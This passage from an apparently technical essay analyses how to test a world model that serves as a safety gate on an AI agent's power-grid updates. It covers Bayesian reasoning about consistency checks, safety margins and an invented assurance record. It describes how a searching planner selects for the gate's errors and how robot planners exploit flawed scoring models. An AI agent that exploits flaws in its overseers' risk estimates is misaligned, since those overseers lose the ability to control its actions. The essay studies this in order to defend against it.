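The same thing happened with a model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. When Fluri and colleagues reworded a randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction rarely changed. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

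### How a planner selects errors

An agent that compares many possible actions can find a world model's errors in much the same way, even if nobody designed it to look for them. Suppose the world model underestimates the harm of 0.1% of candidate updates. If the planner compares 1,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them has an underestimated harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

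A planner that favours low harm estimates will tend to choose actions whose harm has been underestimated. Even if every underestimate violated a check, 3,000 tests without a violation could not rule out an underestimation rate of 0.1%.

The gate can select for underestimates by itself. Suppose all 1,000 updates have a true blackout probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model underestimates that probability a hundredfold for only one of them. The gate correctly blocks the other 999 and lets that one through. The model is right about 99.9% of the updates but wrong about the only one that reaches the grid.

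The chance of an underestimate depends heavily on whether the model's errors are independent. If the 1,000 candidates are variations on ten ideas, and the model's errors affect whole ideas at a time, the chance of an underestimate among them is only about 1%, but a single one may affect a hundred candidates.

Ordinary noise is enough to cause the problem. If candidates have the same true risk and the errors in their harm estimates scatter by 0.7 orders of magnitude, as in the earlier example, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average about 12 times too low, the lowest of 100 about 57 times and the lowest of 1,000 about 190 times. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. An error that affects all the candidates equally does not change their order, so a planner cannot exploit it, but the gate may still pass actions it should block.

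Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found the curse in robot planners. The planners used world models to predict what a camera would show after a series of movements, and chose the series whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, closeness to the picture separated successes from failures very well when measured on actual outcomes, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When measured on the model's predictions, it scored 0.54, hardly better than chance.

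The robot solved 127 of 168 new tasks when Jia and colleagues ignored the model and averaged the movements from 30 similar demonstrations, but at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations. But more search is not always harmful. In two other environments, where the model's errors were small, the planner failed mostly because it had not tried a good action.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports experiments in which good results on held-out data did not protect against this. Bakshi and Bose trained scoring models on people's comparisons of robot movements, then had a planner search for movements with high scores. One model, trained on 300 comparisons to score drawer-opening, agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons. The simulated robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner searched gently, but never when it searched hard.

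Another of their drawer models was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true quality across the planner's proposals. A simulated hopping robot showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on the training data and 0.66 on the proposals. Harder search did help on one task, which was to open a window. Bakshi and Bose conclude that a scoring model can be checked only in the cases where the planner will use it.

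These robots maximized a score and did not have to pass a probability threshold, so the numbers do not transfer to a safety gate. The mechanism does not depend on those details, however. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) observes that it requires only a search, by any method, that concentrates on errors that are rare in the data. The problem may be worse if the agent and the world model come from the same base model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared data can make the acting and evaluating parts of a system fail together.

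### Sampling from the gate's own traffic

The tester should therefore draw questions from the proposals the gate will receive. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare language-model behaviours, using past queries or a small trial release. The grid operator could run the agent for several weeks without installing any of its updates and record every proposal with its full prompt.

These records could be modelled on the ones that Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe for self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that allows or overrides the car's planned movements. They count each of its decisions as one test, and record the software version, the monitor's inputs and conditions such as the weather. They show that if the records give only the number of failures and not their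 type, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a gate, the tester should record whether the implied probability was above or below the stated one, and whether the two were on opposite sides of the threshold.

The tester needs a separate sample of proposals that the planner preferred and the gate passed. A limit on the failure rate across all candidates does not apply to these, because the planner selected them. If the model passes the checks on 3,000 independent proposals of this kind, fewer than 0.1% of similar proposals should fail. This limit accounts for selection only while the planner searches as hard as it did when the sample was taken. If the planner starts comparing 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the tester needs a new sample.

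Dividing proposals into narrower kinds makes each limit more relevant but weaker. With 50,000 clean tests spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of equipment, region and season, each combination has only 50 tests and a limit of 6%. Bishop and Povyakalo's method of adding tests to the rare kinds helps because real traffic may contain very few proposals about the most critical equipment.

The person or system that writes the checks should not share the world model's blind spots. Bakshi and Bose's safest planner used rankings of 100 pairs of its own proposals to decide how hard to search. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the researcher whose judgments had trained the scoring model also ranked the pairs, and in all 10 when the other researcher ranked them.

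The operator could also run the checks on every proposal before the gate passes it. This would remove the need to extrapolate from other proposals, but the planner would then be selecting for proposals that also pass the checks. If the model underestimates the harm of ten candidates and the checks expose nine of them, the planner can still find the tenth, whose harm estimate is wrong but coherent.

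### Proposals with no precedent

Sampling past traffic cannot cover a kind of proposal that has never occurred. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests sampling when new requests resemble past ones. It used a random 30% of 7,725 harmful requests and reliably predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But the 7,725 consisted of 309 requests in 25 wordings each, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. The result supports predictions about new wordings more than about new requests.

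The tester can at least estimate how often the agent will propose new kinds of action. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this rate as the share of past proposals that are the only ones of their kind. If 30 of 3,000 recorded proposals are unique, about 1% of future proposals should be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it has.

That assumption may fail as soon as the gate is switched on. An agent whose usual updates are blocked will try others, which will not appear in a record made before the gate was on. Emergencies also produce unusual proposals, when operators have little time to examine them. Jones and colleagues note that forecasts made in real time are less exposed to such shifts, so the tester should keep sampling after deployment and watch for kinds of proposal that become more common.

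Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a self-driving car enters service in stages, so that the risk stays small while evidence of safe operation builds up. The grid operator could also begin with updates to a single substation. But such an update cannot black out a million people, so the agent's first update to the whole network would raise questions that the earlier stages had not tested.

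## What a passed or failed check should change

The grid operator must make a decision before the agent first updates the whole network. Bayes' rule shows how much the test results should change the operator's belief that the harm estimate is dangerously low.

### The value of a pass

Suppose the operator starts with a 10% probability that the harm estimate is a dangerous underestimate. Each check has 5% power and a 1% false-alarm rate. A dangerous underestimate therefore passes a check 95% of the time, and any other estimate passes 99% of the time. After one pass, the probability of a dangerous underestimate is

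(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.6%.

The probability hardly moves because nearly every estimate passes, good or bad.

The calculation for many checks is easier with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Sixty passes multiply them by 0.084, which leaves a probability of 0.9%.

That result assumes that every dangerous underestimate has a 5% chance of failing each check. A coherent error, which fits all the model's other answers, fails only by false alarm, just as an accurate estimate does. If half of all dangerous underestimates are coherent errors, the operator starts with 5% for coherent errors, 5% for other dangerous underestimates and 90% for everything else. Sixty passes shrink the second group from 5 parts to 0.42, relative to the others, and the probability of a dangerous underestimate becomes

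(5 + 0.42) / (5 + 0.42 + 90) = 5.7%.

With more passes, the 0.42 shrinks towards zero, but the probability never falls below 5/95, or about 5.3%. This lower limit is πs / (1 − π(1 − s)), where π is the starting probability and s is the coherent share.

| Share of dangerous underestimates that are coherent | Floor from a 1% start | Floor from a 10% start | Floor from a 30% start |
|---|---|---|---|
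| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 27.8% |

The tester can measure two of the inputs. Rewording questions shows how often noise causes a false alarm, and planting errors of a known size in the answers shows how often the checks catch them. The 10% is a guess, although the operator could base it on how often the model has underestimated more common harms. The coherent share is also a guess, and is harder to improve because consistency checks miss coherent errors and so can't count them.

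Stronger checks reach the floor in fewer passes. In the earlier noise example, a check that compared four answers on each side caught 98% of hundredfold gaps, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the suspected error is that large and never coherent, one pass on this check lowers the probability of error from 10% to 0.2%, which is better than sixty passes on the weak checks. If half of such errors are coherent, one pass lowers the probability only to 5.4%, and more checks can barely lower it further.

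### Records that are too clean

The sixty passes count as sixty separate pieces of evidence only if the checks are independent. A single fault in the test could make every check pass, so a long run of passes can be a sign that the test is faulty.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot from either Britain or Italy. A test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the maker added the substance the test detects, so the test is positive 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. Five positive results in a row raise the probability of a British origin from 50% to about 95%. Further positive results lower it again, because a test that is wrong 30% of the time would rarely give such a long unbroken run, so the pot is more likely to be contaminated.

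The same can happen to the grid operator. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software fault shows the world model its earlier answers, so that it passes every check. If we ignore coherent errors, the probability of a dangerous underestimate falls from 10% to about 0.4% after 120 passes, then rises to 1.9% after 300 and almost back to 10% after 1,000. It rises because a working test with a 1% false-alarm rate should have produced about ten failures in 1,000 checks, so having none suggests the test is broken. The tester can guard against this by including some contradictory answers that a working test must flag.

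### Responses to a failure

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. With the weak checks, one failure multiplies the odds of a dangerous underestimate by five, raising the probability from 10% to 36%, and it takes 39 passes to cancel that increase. If half of such errors are coherent, one failure raises the probability to 25% instead.

The number of checks matters too. Over sixty checks, a dangerous underestimate that is not coherent should fail about three on average, while an accurate estimate should fail 0.6. One failure in sixty therefore lowers the probability of such an underestimate from 10% to 4.6%. But this calculation counts all failures equally, and a hundredfold gap that persists after rewording is much stronger evidence than a score just over the limit.

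Once the tester has ruled out a fault in the questions, the operator can block the update, use the highest implied probability, or ask again.

Blocking is the simplest response. If a delay costs $100,000 and a blackout costs $10 billion, blocking is cheaper on average whenever the blackout's probability is above 1 in 100,000, which is the gate's threshold. In the grid example, the stated estimate is 1 in 1,000,000 and the pathway implies 1 in 10,000, so blocking is cheaper on average if there is more than about a 9% chance that the pathway figure is right.

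The comparison changes if the old software is dangerous. If the update fixes a security hole that carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of the same blackout, blocking the update would be worse than accepting its 1 in 10,000 risk. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that a gate on an agent's actions needs a conservative default to fall back on. A better default here might be to disconnect the affected controllers from outside networks while engineers review the update.

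Using the highest implied probability blocks fewer updates. The grid update would still fail, at 1 in 10,000. But if the stated estimate were 1 in a billion and the pathway implied 1 in 10 million, the update could pass despite the hundredfold gap, because both figures are far below the threshold.

The drawback is that the highest of several noisy figures is usually too high. With the noise assumed earlier, the highest of ten is typically about 12 times the true risk, so an update with a true risk of 1 in 1,000,000 would appear to have one of about 1 in 80,000, and the gate would block it. Averaging four answers for each figure before choosing the highest reduces the overestimate to about 3.5 times the true risk.

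Repeating a failed check takes only computing time and can show whether the gap was noise, but it is dangerous if the operator stops at the first pass. A check that compares single answers catches a hundredfold gap 52% of the time. If the operator allows up to four attempts and accepts any pass, the gap is caught only when all four attempts fail, which happens 7% of the time. Pooling the four sets of answers would catch it 98% of the time. The operator should therefore fix the number of repeats in advance and count every answer.

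### Averages that hide the warning

Averaging conflicting answers works when they are repeated answers to one question, because the differences are mostly noise. When answers to different questions contradict each other, the one that implies the higher risk may be the only sign of the danger, and averaging would dilute it.

Suppose the tester treats the pathway's probability of 1 in 10,000 as one more estimate of the blackout's probability and averages it with three direct answers of 1 in 1,000,000, using the log-odds average that Paleka and colleagues apply to paraphrases. The result is about 1 in 320,000, so the update passes the gate. The contradiction also disappears from the record, because only the average is left.

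An ordinary average gives about 1 in 39,000, which would block the update. But if there were ten low answers for every high one, the ordinary average would fall to the threshold. With either method, the decision depends on how many times the tester asked each question, which has nothing to do with the risk of a blackout.

### The threshold after a pass

The threshold depends on how harmful a blackout would be, how harmful a delay would be, and the number of updates. A model passing every check changes none of these, so it gives the operator no reason to relax the threshold.

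A pass does reduce the risk that the operator should assign to this update, though not by much. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 if the estimate is a dangerous underestimate and 1 in 1,000,000 if it is not. With a 10% chance of a dangerous underestimate, the overall risk before testing is

0.1 × 1/10,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000,

or about 1 in 92,000. If half of such errors are coherent, sixty passes lower the risk to about 1 in 150,000. That moves this update from just above the threshold to just below it, so the checks can tip a close decision. However, even an unlimited number of passes would lower the risk only to about 1 in 160,000. A reduction of less than half cannot justify a threshold ten times as high.

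Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes a similar imbalance in safety tests generally. Developers must act when a test finds bad behaviour, but a dangerous system may remain in use when the test finds none. A looser threshold for models that pass the checks would also give developers a reason to train models to pass them.

### Evidence from precursors

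The operator can get below the floor only with evidence that can expose coherent errors. Some of these errors affect precursors common enough to count, such as faults that reach the controllers. If half of the coherent errors are of this kind, and the maintenance log would reveal every error in that half, a log that matches the model lowers the floor from 5.3% to 2.7%.

Precursor counts don't test the rarest step. The operator could try to extrapolate from near misses, for example from outages of one hour, six hours and a day to outages of three days, but recent evidence on language models is discouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the trend-fitting method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low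 for all eleven models.

Such forecasts can fail when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. If every long outage in the grid's log came from a storm, the trend describes storm outages and may not predict outages from controller faults. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the system itself so that its near misses predict its worst failures. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a simulated grid of squares with rare traps. Even so, the operator would need to know that the sample includes the kinds of failure that matter.

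### A safety margin

The operator can also allow for error by making the gate stricter than the risk it is willing to accept. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues subtract a margin δ from the accepted risk C. If the model's estimates are within δ of the Bayesian posterior, an estimate below C − δ guarantees that the posterior probability is below C. At the grid's threshold, δ would have to be smaller than 0.001 percentage points, which is very demanding for a language model.

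For rare harms, it is better to express the error bound as a ratio. If no estimate is more than k times too low, a gate that requires estimates of at most C/k will never pass an action whose true risk is above C. With k = 10, the grid's gate would require an estimate of at most 1 in 1,000,000, so the update, estimated at exactly that, would still pass. With k = 100, the limit would be 1 in 10,000,000, and the gate would block the update, along with every update whose risk is correctly estimated at 1 in 1,000,000.

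Noise sets a minimum for the margin k. If single answers scatter by 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 14 covers 95% of them. A planner that picks the lowest of 100 estimates needs a larger margin, since that estimate is on average about 57 times too low. Nobody can measure how much to add for a bias that affects every answer. A margin based on the distance from the posterior gives no protection when the posterior underestimates the hazard.

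The operator must also account for the number of updates. If each of a thousand updates a year carries the full threshold risk of 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. A budget of 1 in 1,000 per year would allow each of the thousand updates a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A low harm estimate can be an average that hides a dangerous possibility. Suppose the world model includes three theories of how the grid's protection works.

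| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the update causes the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Protection almost never fails | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| Main and backup protection fail independently | 9% | 1 in 10 million |
| One software flaw can disable both | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

The average is about 1 in 1,000,000, so the update passes the gate. If the third theory is true, that estimate is coherent but dangerously low.

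The cautious gate in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues would use the highest harm probability among the plausible theories instead. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, then divides each theory's probability by the total for itself and all those above it. A theory counts as plausible if this ratio is at least α. The ratio is 9/99, or 9.1%, for the second theory and 1% for the third. The rule is therefore cautious only if α is small enough. If α is 0.5%, the gate keeps all three theories, uses a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 and blocks the update. If α is 5%, it drops the third theory and uses 1 in 10 million, which is ten times lower than the ordinary average.

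The paper proves that if α is less than δ × P, where P is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound never falls below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. This holds because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ × P is at most δ, so the theory probably stays among those the gate keeps. For a prior of 1% and 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05%.

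This guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If the world model gives it none, no value of α will bring it into the set. More data may not help either. In one of the paper's examples, a model includes only two theories, that a coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails, but the real coin is fair. The model's probabilities swing forever between almost all on one theory and almost all on the other. A grid model that left out the possibility of a shared software flaw would have the same problem, and people cannot check the prior of a theory they have not thought of.

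Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on the toy problem with explosions. Each of the ten options, or arms, has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the payoff. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from the payoffs. It favours options with high expected payoffs. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

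When α was close to zero, the gate blocked nearly all actions, which kept both explosions and rewards low. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed similarly to a gate that used the average harm probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

A further test compared the bound with the true probability of harm over 10,000 episodes with random choices and no gate. With a large α, the bound was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Across all actions, it was too low less often than the theory allowed, but only because it did better on the less dangerous ones. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss the failures on the more dangerous actions, which matter most.

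The theoretical guarantee was weak at those settings. Each list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001. The paper leaves open how to limit overcaution, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The experiment also had only 1,024 known theories and harms common enough to observe, whereas a language model that answers questions about a power grid has no known set of theories to check.

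### A record for the grid update

Engineers in safety-critical industries present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates these industries often require, typically less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers normally also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They recommend placing simpler, well-understood systems around the AI as guards.

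A short record like this would let someone else judge the grid operator's decision. The results below are invented. The smallest detectable error is the gap that a check would flag 80% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate, four answers per question and the noise assumed earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this update, the chance within a year of a blackout that lasts over three days and affects at least a million people is at most 1 in 100,000 |
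| Stated harm estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pathway check | Failed, with an implied probability of 1 in 10,000. Smallest detectable error: 17-fold |
| First-week check | Passed. Smallest detectable error: 37-fold, if nearly all the risk falls in the first week |
| Complement check | Discarded, because the model answered 99.99% even for an update that only changes screen colours |
| Precursors | 11 controller faults in 1,000 similar updates; 9 protection failures in 200 injected faults; no data on the last step |
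| Actions covered | Controller updates in calm weather, chosen by a planner that compares 100 candidates |
| Actions not covered | Updates during storms or emergencies, and updates that change main and backup protection together |
| Errors not tested | Coherent errors in the last step of the pathway, and pathways that nobody has proposed |
| Decision | Block the update and keep the current software, which has no known urgent fault |

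The precursor counts narrow the dispute to how often a lasting blackout follows a protection failure. Based on those counts, the chance of a fault followed by a protection failure is about 1.1% × 4.5%, or 1 in 2,000. The stated harm estimate can then be right only if a lasting blackout follows about 1 in 500 protection failures, but the model's own estimate of that fraction was 1 in 5. The claim holds only if the fraction is below about 1 in 50.

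The operator can ask the protection engineers that question. If they show that the figure is well below 1 in 50, the tester should correct the pathway answer, look for other pathways and run the checks again before the operator reconsiders the update. If they cannot, the update stays blocked.

If the pathway check had passed, the entry would read "no gap found; smallest detectable error 17-fold", and the threshold would stay at 1 in 100,000. Whether the check passes or fails, the record should list the version of the world model, the format of its prompts and the number of candidates the planner compares. If any of these changes, the operator needs a new record.
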